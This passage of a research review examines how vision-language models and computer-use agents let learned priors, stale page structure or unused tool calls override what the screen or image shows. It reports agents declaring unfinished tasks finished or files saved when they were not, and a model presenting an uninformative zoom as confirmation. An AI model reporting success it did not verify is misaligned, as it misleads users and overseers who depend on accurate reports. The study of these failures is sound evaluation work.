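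The 0.198 correlation is also weak evidence, because it comes from only seven models and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. The distances are also on different scales, from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus, so ranking models by distance may reflect the size of their internal numbers more than how well they see.

### Swapping and steering internal states

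Probes cannot show that a hidden state affects the answer, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran a model on the yellow banana and saved its hidden states at one layer. Then they ran it on the blue banana and replaced that layer's states with the saved ones. Across nine models, with 100 pictures each, this changed the answer from the picture's colour to the usual one in 60–84% of cases. Replacing only the last token's state, the standard method for text models, did so in at most 1%. The image tokens accounted for most of the effect, and nearly all of it in the larger models, while the text tokens accounted for almost none.

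The experiment shows that colour information is spread across the image tokens, at a depth where it still determines the answer. But feeding in the yellow banana's states is much like showing the model a yellow banana. The perceptual explanation therefore also predicts "yellow", so the swap does not show a prior overriding the colour in the picture. The researchers saw no changes from the usual colour to the picture's colour and concluded that the influence runs one way. However, the saved states all came from ordinary pictures, so they contained no blue to restore. A stronger test would start from a wrong "yellow" answer and recover "blue" by changing only the processing after the model has encoded the picture.

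The steering experiment comes closer to that. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary pictures from the average for odd-coloured ones, then added a multiple of the difference to every token while the model ran. In a second version, they used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits hidden states into separate features, to strengthen 50 features linked to the picture and weaken 50 linked to the prior. The largest gain was in InternVL2, whose accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.4% on 293 pictures. Steering corrected 14 of about 48 wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

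Steering worked best near the start of the network. At InternVL2's crossover layer, it raised scores by at most 0.3 points, which is surprising if errors come from competition at that layer between what the model sees and what it expects. The researchers suggest that an intervention must come before this competition develops. The scores cover pictures with altered colours, so they would also rise if steering simply made the model more likely to give unusual answers.

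### Worked examples in the prompt

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues at Princeton tested the two explanations using only prompts. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed the model other animals, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct answer. These examples contain no information about the peacock picture, so if they correct the model's answer, the model could already count the peacock's legs. If the error persists, it probably could not.

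The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 counterfactual ones, with questions about leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects. Adding 16 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on counterfactual pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on the two sets combined.

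Learning the answer format should help with both kinds of picture, so Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to a weaker influence of the prior. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, so it had little room to improve.

The examples may also have worked by changing what the model expected. Where possible, half of them were counterfactual, so the model could infer that odd pictures were common in this test and reasonably assign the usual answer a lower prior. That would be a different mechanism from looking more carefully, but it would not support the perceptual explanation either. A model that had merely learned to avoid the usual answer would have done much worse on ordinary pictures. In leg counting, Qwen3-VL 235B did slightly worse on ordinary animals, losing 6.3 points, but gained 29.4 on altered ones.

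In a further experiment, blocking some image tokens made models more accurate, which is harder to explain if their errors come from having too little information. Wang and colleagues used decoding tools to label image tokens by meaning. They separated tokens that support the usual answer, such as those that decode to "peacock", from tokens that support the right one, such as those that decode to "leg". When they blocked the first kind, without giving the model any examples, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL 32B gained 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens had a smaller effect on every task.

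A few examples can help a model use an ability it already has, but they did not consistently help where the ability itself was unreliable. The gains in leg counting shrank for animals with four or five legs. To remove the prior, Wang and colleagues tested 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. The examples raised accuracy on some counts and lowered it on others, including 10 and 15. Small models also gained less, and the examples lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy on objects facing an unusual way by 11.5 points.

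### Priors in a caption and in the rules of a game

Strong priors can also come from the text around a picture. In one case from Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The words suggest volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. The researchers checked a model's perception in three steps before looking at the word it filled in:

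- Is soccer being played at all?
- Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball?
- Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? (The right answer to both is no.)

The first analysis covered captions where the model's guess from the text alone was wrong. When the picture did not correct the guess, four small open models still passed the first check 64–93% of the time and the second 74–89%, but the third only 16–30%. When the picture did correct it, they passed the third check 53–61% of the time.

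The right answer to every question in the first two checks is yes, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will pass both without seeing much. This tendency could explain part of the gap between the checks, even though the models seem at first to have seen the soccer and then failed to rule out the volleyball.

Fang and colleagues then took only the cases where a model passed all three checks. They measured the strength of the prior by how strongly the model preferred its text-only guess $\hat{w}$ to the correct word $w^*$ when it had no picture:

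$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat{w}\mid\text{text})}{P(\hat{w}\mid\text{text})+P(w^*\mid\text{text})}$$

In all five models, final accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when this score was at least 0.99, meaning odds of at least 99 to 1 for the wrong word, than when the prior was weaker. The largest drop comes from ten errors in 99 cases with the stronger priors, compared with one in 43 with the weaker ones.

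Accuracy still stayed at about 90% or higher, so a strong prior seldom overrode perception that had passed every check. But the checks probably remove many cases of override in advance, because the third often requires the model to reject the answer that the prior favours. In some captions, a slight rewording, such as replacing "up to her" with "in front of her", weakened the prior and changed the final word. The researchers selected these captions to show that the effect exists, and they do not claim that the prior was the only cause.

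Another way to hold perception constant is to keep the picture and change the rules. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) gave 14 models pictures of finished boards from four games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and asked who had won or lost. In tic-tac-toe, three in a row wins under the standard rules but loses under the inverse rules, which the prompt stated. The models averaged 67.1% with the standard rules and 52.5% with the inverse ones, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% with the standard rules and 76.4% with the inverse ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better with the inverse rules.

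The boards were the same in both conditions, so what the models could see cannot explain the gap. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels KAP and POM reduced the gap from 14.6 points to 2.3. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, the gap returned to almost 13 points. The models could apply an unfamiliar rule to the board, but the word "winner", or even the idea of a good outcome, made them more likely to fall back on the familiar one.

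The familiar rule here conflicts with the instructions, not with the picture, so this is not strictly prior override. It also has little to do with vision. When Alam replaced the picture with a board typed out in text characters, the models still scored lower with the inverse rules (58.6%) than with the standard ones (69.2%). An experimenter who saw only the wrong answers about the pictures could easily have blamed poor visual perception.

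### Pictures where a prior gives no answer

The best evidence for the perceptual explanation comes from tasks that have no familiar answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) introduced a set of these called ActiveVision. It has 85 generated pictures across 17 tasks, such as counting enclosed regions, following a route through a maze and finding differences between two outlines. The tasks are designed so that no short description of the picture contains the answer, which forces a viewer to keep looking back. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

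GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without the picture, the same as it scored with the picture when reasoning was off, so clues in the questions explain very little. The models undercounted, and by a larger percentage when there were more items to count. On the tracing tasks, they usually lost the route within the first two steps.

When asked for a difference between two panels, the models missed 73–100% of the real differences but reported a false one at most 21% of the time. The researchers interpret "same" as a safe default for a model that cannot resolve the details. In this way, a failure of perception can produce an answer that looks as if it came from expectation, as in the perceptual explanation of the yellow banana.

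Letting models write their own image-analysis code raised the scores to 50.6% for Claude Fable 5, 37.6% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The code made mistakes on realistic textures, and the models often failed to notice. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as an open path, and Claude accepted the route even though the marked-up picture it had just produced showed the error. An agent that checks its work with screenshots has the same weakness if it cannot read them reliably.

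ActiveVision is deliberately hard and has only five pictures per task. Tracing a tangled loop is much harder than naming the colour of a large object, so its low scores do not mean that models fail to see that a banana is blue. Models seem to miss some details, and to see others but answer from expectation. Probes detect an object's colour early in the network, and Vo and colleagues' probe also recovered leg counts, but many models appear unable to follow long routes or detect fine differences. For details of intermediate difficulty, a model may extract a signal too weak to outweigh the prior, so better vision could reduce these errors even when the model already detects some of the evidence.

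The models behind these scores also date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones do better on other visual tests. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra spots mistakes in assembled furniture from a single photograph about 80% of the time. The best model of November 2025 did so 28% of the time. Scientific images remain difficult. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had tools for running code and inspecting the images, and it answered 64% of the 161 tasks correctly in all three attempts. Neither test pairs images with a familiar answer that contradicts them, so the results do not show how often the newer models let a prior override what they see.

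### Does longer reasoning draw a model away from the picture?

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each step builds on the text before it, so the picture might have less influence as the chain gets longer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (May 2025) found signs of this in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* They compared eight reasoning models with their base models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On five tests of perception, every reasoning model did worse than its base model.

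The researchers then examined attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from other tokens. The reasoning model they analysed gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions than its base model did, and the difference grew as its reasoning got longer. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after a normal amount of reasoning but answered wrongly when made to reason for longer.

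Liu and colleagues varied the length of a model's reasoning by setting a token limit, adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, and steering its hidden states. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematical ones. An empty reasoning section lowered accuracy on both, so some reasoning helped with perception even in this study.

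The reasoning models had also received extra training that the base models had not, and this could weaken perception regardless of how long the reasoning is. In the same study, models trained on worked solutions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) lost more accuracy than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Varying the reasoning length within one model avoids this problem, but steering the model's hidden states to lengthen its reasoning may damage its answers in other ways. Attention is also an imperfect measure, because a model can use a detail it copied from the image earlier without attending to the image again.

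Newer tests show little sign that longer reasoning does harm, though none measured attention. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting, which cost almost a hundred times as much per picture. Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve at 31 times the cost. Reasoning helped slightly with the counterfactual pictures in Alzahrani and colleagues' study.

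Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped much more in Alam's games, where the models had to apply a rule as well as read a board. It raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 85.0% with the standard rules and from 52.5% to 74.1% with the inverse ones, which left a gap of 10.9 points. With reasoning and meaningless labels, the two scores were 84.8% and 84.1%, so removing the familiar words nearly closed the gap that remained with reasoning alone.

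Looking at the image repeatedly while reasoning does not guarantee a better answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol on the scientific images, but the two models scored 60% and 59%.

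## Computer-use agents that trust page code over the screen

A computer-use agent can receive the same screen as both a screenshot and page structure. In a browser, the structure usually comes from the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that make up a page. In other programs, it often comes from the accessibility tree, which screen readers also use.

Page structure gives the exact wording of small text and lets a model pick element 14 from a numbered list instead of estimating coordinates. A screenshot shows colours, pictures and layout, and it works for programs that supply no usable structure. According to *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), early agents read only page text, later research systems added screenshots, and recent commercial agents such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude computer use work from pixels. *GUITAR-Bench* (November 2026), which tests agents that look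 for software defects, also supplies only screenshots, because structure may not be available. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source applications, using the versions current on 1 January 2026. Of these, 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only page structure and 27% used both.

The page structure and the screenshot can differ. The software may record the page structure just before a price changes and take the screenshot just after. An element can stay in the page structure after it has disappeared from the screen. A web developer may give a button one label for screen readers and show a different one on the screen.

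Page structure is a second input that arrives with the screenshot, so an agent that repeats an outdated line of it is not showing prior override. In both problems, the model reads the screen correctly when the screen is its only source of information, but reports something different when another source disagrees. The problem is easier to study with page structure because researchers can edit a line of text more easily than what a model has learned.

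### A correct reading that loses to the code

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) measured this pattern with 735 probes. Each probe is a question about one detail of a real web, phone or desktop screen, such as the words on a highlighted control, and the correct answer is whatever the screen displays.

In one probe, the control reads "Reservations". The researchers kept the screenshot, changed the matching line of page structure to "Budget Truck", and asked the model to choose between the two labels. In other conditions, they altered the screenshot instead, supplied both sources in agreement, or supplied only one of them. Only one source changes at a time, so any change in the answer must be caused by that source.

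The main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), covers only the probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. It is the share of those probes on which the model gives the false value once it also has the altered structure:

$$\text{PFG}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{swap}}=b_i\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of probes answered correctly from the screenshot alone, $\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{swap}}$ is the answer to probe $i$ with the altered structure present, and $b_i$ is the false value. The bracket equals 1 when the answer matches the false value and 0 otherwise.

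InternVL3-8B, a small open model, shows how this works. The researchers altered the text of a web control in 120 probes. From the screenshots alone, the model answered 89.2% correctly, or about 107. With the altered structure beside the same screenshots, it gave the false value for 74.7% of those 107, or about 80, so its PFG is 0.75. All seven models had a substantial gap on these probes:

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | PFG |
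|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 0.75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 0.45 |

Some correct readings were probably lucky guesses, and a model may have inferred others from the rest of the page. The researchers therefore showed the four open models only a tight crop of the control. The models read at least 91% of the crops correctly, and recalculating the gap on those probes changed it by at most six points.

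Much of the effect comes from the false string itself. When the researchers blanked the tokens that spelled it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input, 63% of the answers that had followed the structure changed back to the value on the screen. Blanking the same number of random structure tokens changed only 3%.

The models did not copy everything in the structure. When the structure described a phone icon as a text label, the five more capable general models followed the screen on 80–98% of probes, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 42% and OS-Atlas-7B on 40%. OS-Atlas-7B is an agent model trained to act on lists of screen elements, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training taught it to rely on those lists.

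Two people answered 120 of the probes after seeing both sources and chose the false value 3% of the time, but they were told to pick the on-screen value, while the models' prompt did not say which source to believe. When the prompt called the screenshot authoritative, GPT-5.4 followed the structure on 10% of the web-text probes, down from 55%, compared with 5% for the people. Just putting the image before the structure cut GPT-5.4's rate to 24%. Much of its error therefore came from a poor default for which source to follow when the prompt didn't specify one.

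### Outdated structure on real pages

Edited pages might contain conflicts that never arise in practice, so the researchers also crawled 38 live websites and found 225 elements whose structure and appearance disagreed. An audit confirmed the on-screen value for 182 of them.

The four open models repeated outdated values from the structure far more often than they repeated descriptions. When the structure held a description of the element, such as a screen-reader label, the models gave it as the visible text at most 8% of the time. When it held an older value of a ticker, clock or counter, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the older value on 38% of probes, OS-Atlas-7B on 45%, Qwen3-VL-30B on 76% and InternVL3-8B on 88%.

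Only 42 probes, from 11 sites, had outdated values. The crawler also created the delay itself by recording the structure, waiting, and then taking the screenshot. The result shows what these models do with an outdated copy but not how often an agent receives one.

A separate test used Android screens whose structure listed elements that were missing from the display. Two people confirmed 114 of these "ghost" elements. Given both the screenshot and the structure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% of them as visible and InternVL3-8B reported 94%. Poor perception was partly responsible, since the four open models correctly reported only 45–77% of the elements as absent when given the screenshot alone. But even when InternVL3-8B had answered correctly from the screenshot, it changed its answer to "visible" 93% of the time after the structure was added.

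Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19% of the ghost elements as visible, although it was among the worst models on outdated text. It behaved as if it had learned to check whether an element was there without getting better at checking the element's text.

In earlier hand labels for this collection of Android screens, 37.4% of screens had at least one ghost. The real share may be lower, because the two auditors confirmed only 114 of the 250 candidates taken from those labels.

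### From a wrong label to a wrong click

Zhang and colleagues next asked agents to click an element with a given label, on an emulated phone and in small web tasks. They swapped the labels of two elements in the structure but left the screenshot and all positions unchanged. In 80–100% of cases, three open models, which chose from a numbered list, clicked the element that had that label in the altered structure. When the structure and screenshot agreed, the models made errors at most 5% of the time.

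The numbered list makes this a harsh test. To click correctly, the model has to find the target in the screenshot, match its position to an entry in the list, and choose that entry even though its label is wrong. Some wrong clicks may therefore come from the difficulty of expressing the right answer. Changing how Qwen2.5-VL-7B named its target on the phone screens had a very large effect:

| How the model names its target | Follows the altered structure | Wrong clicks, sources agree | Wrong clicks, sources conflict |
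|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 43% | 50% |
| Element identifier | 64% | 12% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 90% | 4% | 95% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% | 100% |

Using coordinates largely protected the model from the false label, but it missed 43% of targets even when there was no conflict. Models trained to give coordinates did better. In the web tasks, UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B followed the altered structure 3–4% of the time and clicked wrongly 5% and 11% of the time, respectively. Coordinates did not help when the researchers added a listed element with no visible counterpart. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still clicked where the element was supposed to be in 84% of cases.

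In a click test with 120 web-text conflicts, GPT-5.4 made the wrong click in 65% of the cases where its stated answer had followed the page structure and in 26% of those where it had followed the screen. In all the other cases it reported that it could not find the target, so it never clicked correctly, even when it had read the screen correctly.

A wrong first click was hard to recover from. Three open models each attempted 62 short web episodes of up to six clicks, and completed 77–86% of them when the page structure and the screen agreed. Swapping two labels at the first step cut success to 21–29%, even though every later observation was accurate. When the first click followed the page structure instead of the screen, the models recovered in 41–63% of the episodes that normally take one click, but in at most 3% of those that take two or more.

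The tasks may account for much of this. Almost half of the episodes involved clicking a sequence of buttons, where a mistake may be impossible to undo, and the researchers describe the mechanism as committing to an unrecoverable branch. The 3% figure is better evidence of how much harm one wrong click can do than of whether these models notice their mistakes.

### Remedies on the same click tasks

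The study compares three remedies with an undefended baseline, using the same tasks and four open models:

- A prompt tells the model to give priority to the pixels.
- A certificate check crops the element that the model wants to click, asks whether the pixels show the target, and refuses the click if they do not.
- A consistency gate makes the same check, but instead of refusing, it searches the other elements on the screen for one whose pixels do show the target.

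The table shows the ranges across the four models on the web tasks. A refused click counts as an error because it leaves the task undone.

| Remedy | Errors, swapped labels | Clicks that follow the structure, swapped labels | Errors, ghost elements | Clicks that follow the structure, ghost elements | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% | 76–99% | 69–95% | 0 |
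| Prompt | 95–100% | 92–97% | 73–99% | 63–95% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 96–100% | 22–38% | 79–99% | 0% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 56–75% | 28–43% | 46–66% | 3–7% | 1.8–2.0 |

The certificate check prevented most harmful clicks but left almost all the tasks unfinished, because it refused 59–77% of the actions with swapped labels. It also refused some good clicks, and errors on the phone screens rose to as much as 48% even when the sources agreed. A refusal may still be the best available outcome for an irreversible payment.

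The gate was the only remedy that reduced both harmful clicks and overall errors. It was much less effective on crowded phone screens, where error rates with swapped labels stayed at 68–94% and each action needed 3.3–5.5 extra model calls. It also relies on the listed positions being correct, so swapping the positions as well as the labels would defeat it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt works for answers but not for actions. Their evidence that it works for answers comes from GPT-5.4, but they compared remedies on open models that mostly had to choose from a numbered list. These experiments therefore don't show whether GPT-5.4 would click correctly if it had the same prompt and could choose any coordinates.

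### The case for reading program state

Agents are sometimes right to trust the page code over the screen. In another test, Zhang and colleagues blurred the target until it was unreadable. Without page structure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B scored 54% and 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With correct page structure, they scored 95% and 100%.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, July 2026) argues that agents should work mainly from program state, meaning the files, application data and DOM behind the screen. Many different states can produce the same screenshot. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that adds up the cells above it. When two states look identical on screen, a single screenshot cannot show which one is present, however good the model's vision is. An agent can often find out by clicking the cell or scrolling,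 but reading the file takes one step.

In their system, the main agent reads and edits program state through code and hands visual tasks to a separate agent that operates the screen. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks. The system fully completed 26.9% of them, compared with 20.6% for the same model in a standard screenshot-based setup. Average partial credit rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

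The system completed about seven more tasks, a gain that could be due to chance. It also added a planning tool and a final check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching from pixels to code. Removing one component at a time is more informative. Partial credit fell most, to 51.3%, when the main agent had no specialist to call on and operated the screen itself.

With only a command line, the model earned 45.9% partial credit, even less than the screenshot-based setup. The full system called its screen-operating agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks, but some jobs, such as judging a layout or dragging an object, require seeing the screen. On a set of shorter tasks, the two approaches had similar completion rates, 78.4% and 77.3%.

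The final check inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. In one run, it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder. But it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. Most of these contained wrong values, and even with direct access to the data, the check tended to misinterpret the source material in the same way as the main agent.

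The two July studies conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues have the agent query a file or database when it needs an answer, and the saved file is often what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues tested false or outdated copies of page structure. The file is better evidence than the screen for a formula in a cell, but the screen is better for a ticker that has just moved or text that the user has typed but not saved.

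Researchers also differ on which source to treat as the truth. Zhang and colleagues score answers against the pixels. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) uses the DOM instead, in an example where an agent tries to click "Submit" on a payment form whose buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that repeats an outdated DOM value would be wrong by the first standard and right by the second.

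Some designs use both sources for different purposes. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (November 2026) describes a system that returns a new screenshot of the window 0.8 seconds after each successful mouse or keyboard action, and checks the document itself for the saved result.

### Do learned expectations override the screen?

Evidence that priors from training override a clear screen is much thinner than the evidence about page structure. In the closest test, by Wu and colleagues, agents clicked switches that were already in the requested position. The agents may have expected the switches to be off, but a habit of acting on any instruction would produce the same clicks.

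Zhang and colleagues say that an agent's step-by-step beliefs may not come from what it sees, citing *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness...* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). That study split models' reasoning into individual claims and used automatic detectors to check each one against the images. The share of supported claims fell from 71.2% in the first quarter of a task to 52.8% in the last.

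This would fit a growing reliance on expectation, but also misperception or accumulating errors. The study's main result is a correlation of 0.83 between a model's share of supported claims and its performance on unfamiliar material, based on eight models and three tests. The tests cover video questions, indoor navigation and household tasks, but no computer screens, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Hiding relevant objects in the video test cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 22.1 points, so it relied considerably on the images. The study suggests a way to measure the problem in computer-use agents but provides little evidence that they have it.

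In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the screenshots from agents taking psychology experiments in a browser, but still gave them the page text. The agents ran on four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-nano. Their scores fell by 31–53% on the four tasks tested, and the drop was statistically significant on three.

The agents depended on the screenshots, but perhaps not for reading the test material. Without them, scores fell by 49% on a task about phishing emails, although the page text contained the emails in full, and by 53% on a task about the direction of moving dots, which a single screenshot cannot show. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the agents used the screenshots mainly to navigate the page. The remaining scores do not measure the models' priors, because the agents still had the page text.

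The blurred screens are a cleaner ablation. When two models could not read the target and had no page structure, their accuracy fell almost to chance, so they could infer very little about the answer from expectation alone. But both options in a typical probe were plausible phrases from the page. A test of strong priors would need screens where the model can be nearly certain what to expect but the screen clearly shows something else, as in a picture of a five-legged dog.

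An agent might also continue a familiar routine without using the current screen. A history-only baseline would test this by giving the model its earlier actions but no current screenshot. *Less is More* (2025) reports a related comparison on phone tasks with Qwen2-VL-2B. The model chose the right step 62.5% of the time from the current screen alone and 66.0% of the time when it also had its last four actions. This comparison does not show how well the model would have done with only those actions.

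*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when an action has an unexpected result. It uses 222 screens that ask for login details. Each appears once after an action that should lead to it, such as tapping "Sign in", and once after an unrelated action, such as tapping "View order". The models were given the action and the screens before and after it, and judged whether the result made sense. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well as the researchers' own detector, which ranked the two cases correctly in 219 of the 222 pairs. Strong models can therefore notice an unexpected result when asked to look for one. The test did not require them to act, so an agent busy with a longer task might still miss it.

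### Reports of changes that never happened

Agents sometimes report a result that the screen does not support. In *CogArena*, 191 of 400 sessions ended because the agent declared the experiment finished when it was not. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that agents in an earlier benchmark, WorkArena, invented buttons or wrongly assumed that an action had succeeded. *HalluClear* (2026) classifies misreadings of a screen's overall state as "screenshot state hallucination". These errors could occur because the agent expects success and overlooks contrary evidence, or because it misreads the page, loses track of the task or stops too early.

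Developers sometimes write prompts that let the model assume its actions succeeded. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the model screenshots from before and after an action and a written account of what changed. Its prompt tells the model to "absolutely trust the text" if the account and the screenshots conflict. It also says that a correct click may, in rare cases, change nothing visible, and that the model can then assume the click worked. This is reasonable advice for choosing a brush colour, but a model that applied it to a failed click on "Save" would carry on with the work unsaved.

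Shao and colleagues looked for the origins of such errors in 335 confirmed failures from their 40 applications:

| Where the failure starts | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | 26.3% |
| Planning the next step | 104 | 31.0% |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result | 61 | 18.2% |

These shares do not measure how often users encounter each kind of failure. The researchers confirmed 99 failures from reports on GitHub, a software-hosting site, then looked for the same faults in the other applications and counted each one they could reproduce.

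About 35 of the 88 observation failures involved something that did not exist. One browser agent said it had saved a file that it never wrote, and a phone agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements. These failures are the most likely to come from a model acting on expectation, although the researchers attribute them to software that failed to check whether the file or element existed.

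In most of the other cases, the model received incomplete or incorrect information, or the software matched the right target to the wrong location. One desktop agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked "Send", but its own transparent status window lay over the button and received the click. The screenshot showed the button but not which window was on top. Another agent's software described every display as 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its real size. The model would not have corrected either observation by weighing its sources better.

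Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without a crash or error message. Skyvern, a browser agent outside the original 40, had a function that performed an action on a page and then returned "completed" without checking the page again. A model that relied on that message would have had no sign that anything had gone wrong.

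## Tools that are called but whose results go unused

An agent can ask for better evidence, receive it, and still give the answer it would have given without it. Tool calls in a log show only that the agent requested something, even if a long list of them makes the work look careful. To learn whether a result made a difference, researchers need to remove it and check whether the answer changes.

Visual tool use, also called "thinking with images", suits this kind of test. A model receives a large photograph and a question about a small detail, such as the material of a glove. Before answering, it can select a rectangle in the photograph, and software returns an enlarged crop of that area. The model can repeat this several times, but it keeps the original photograph throughout, so it can always answer without using the crops.

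### With the tool, without it, and with the wrong crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, mapped the causal paths from a photograph and a question to an answer:

- The model answers directly from the original photograph.
- The model requests a crop, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
- The request itself affects the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that has just written that it will zoom in to confirm the glove is rubber may become more confident in "rubber" for that reason alone.

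The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool. They then let the models use the tool but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the photograph. The table shows accuracy on V\*, a set of 191 questions about fine detail.

| Model | No tool | Tool | Tool, every crop replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
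| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes requested about one crop per question, but did equally well with the right crops, the wrong crops and no crops. Changing the crops also barely affected Thyme's scores, but Thyme averaged only 0.1 calls per question, so there were few crops to change.

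Mini-o3's accuracy collapsed, partly because it detected the problem and kept retrying. When it requested the glove and received another part of the scene, it wrote that it must have missed and tried a new rectangle. Its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and it reached the limit of 12 on 85% of the questions. Any question still unanswered at the limit scored zero.

The researchers therefore repeated the test and made the models answer when they reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0%, but Mini-o3 reached only 36.6%. Wang and colleagues say the remaining drop is consistent with a loss of useful visual evidence. Lost evidence can explain only part of it, because Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops. The wrong crops must also have misled or distracted it. The drop shows that crops affect Mini-o3's answers, but it is much larger than the benefit the right crops normally provide.

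Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when its crops were replaced with plain black images, which are obviously faulty, and about half that with random crops, which look plausible. In the glove example, it treated the black image as a technical problem and went back to the original photograph. DeepEyes suggested rubber for the same question before zooming in, and then received coloured noise. It didn't mention the noise, and wrote that the glove "is indeed" flexible and looks like rubber. It could have taken those details from the original photograph, but it presented them as if the zoom had confirmed them.

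### How much one crop adds

Replacing every crop also changes what the model does next, so the researchers measured the effect of single crops too. They stopped the model at a given point, made it start its answer, and read the probability of each option. The answer margin $g$ is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. They measured it before the call ($g_{i-1}$), after the call with the real crop ($g_i^{\text{real}}$), and after the same call with an irrelevant crop ($g_i^{\text{cf}}$). Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two increases:

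$$\text{VEG}_i=(g_i^{\text{real}}-g_{i-1})-(g_i^{\text{cf}}-g_{i-1})=g_i^{\text{real}}-g_i^{\text{cf}}$$

For DeepEyes, the real crop raised the margin by 0.412 on average, while an irrelevant crop raised it by 0.359. About 87% of the apparent benefit therefore came with making the tool call, whatever the crop showed, which leaves 0.053 for the content of the image.

Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.359 to the act of calling the tool. Some of it may come from the measurement, since the reading before the call interrupts the model as it is about to request a crop, when its preference may be less settled. VEG can also miss a delayed benefit because it captures the model's preference as soon as the crop arrives, before the model has written any reasoning about it.

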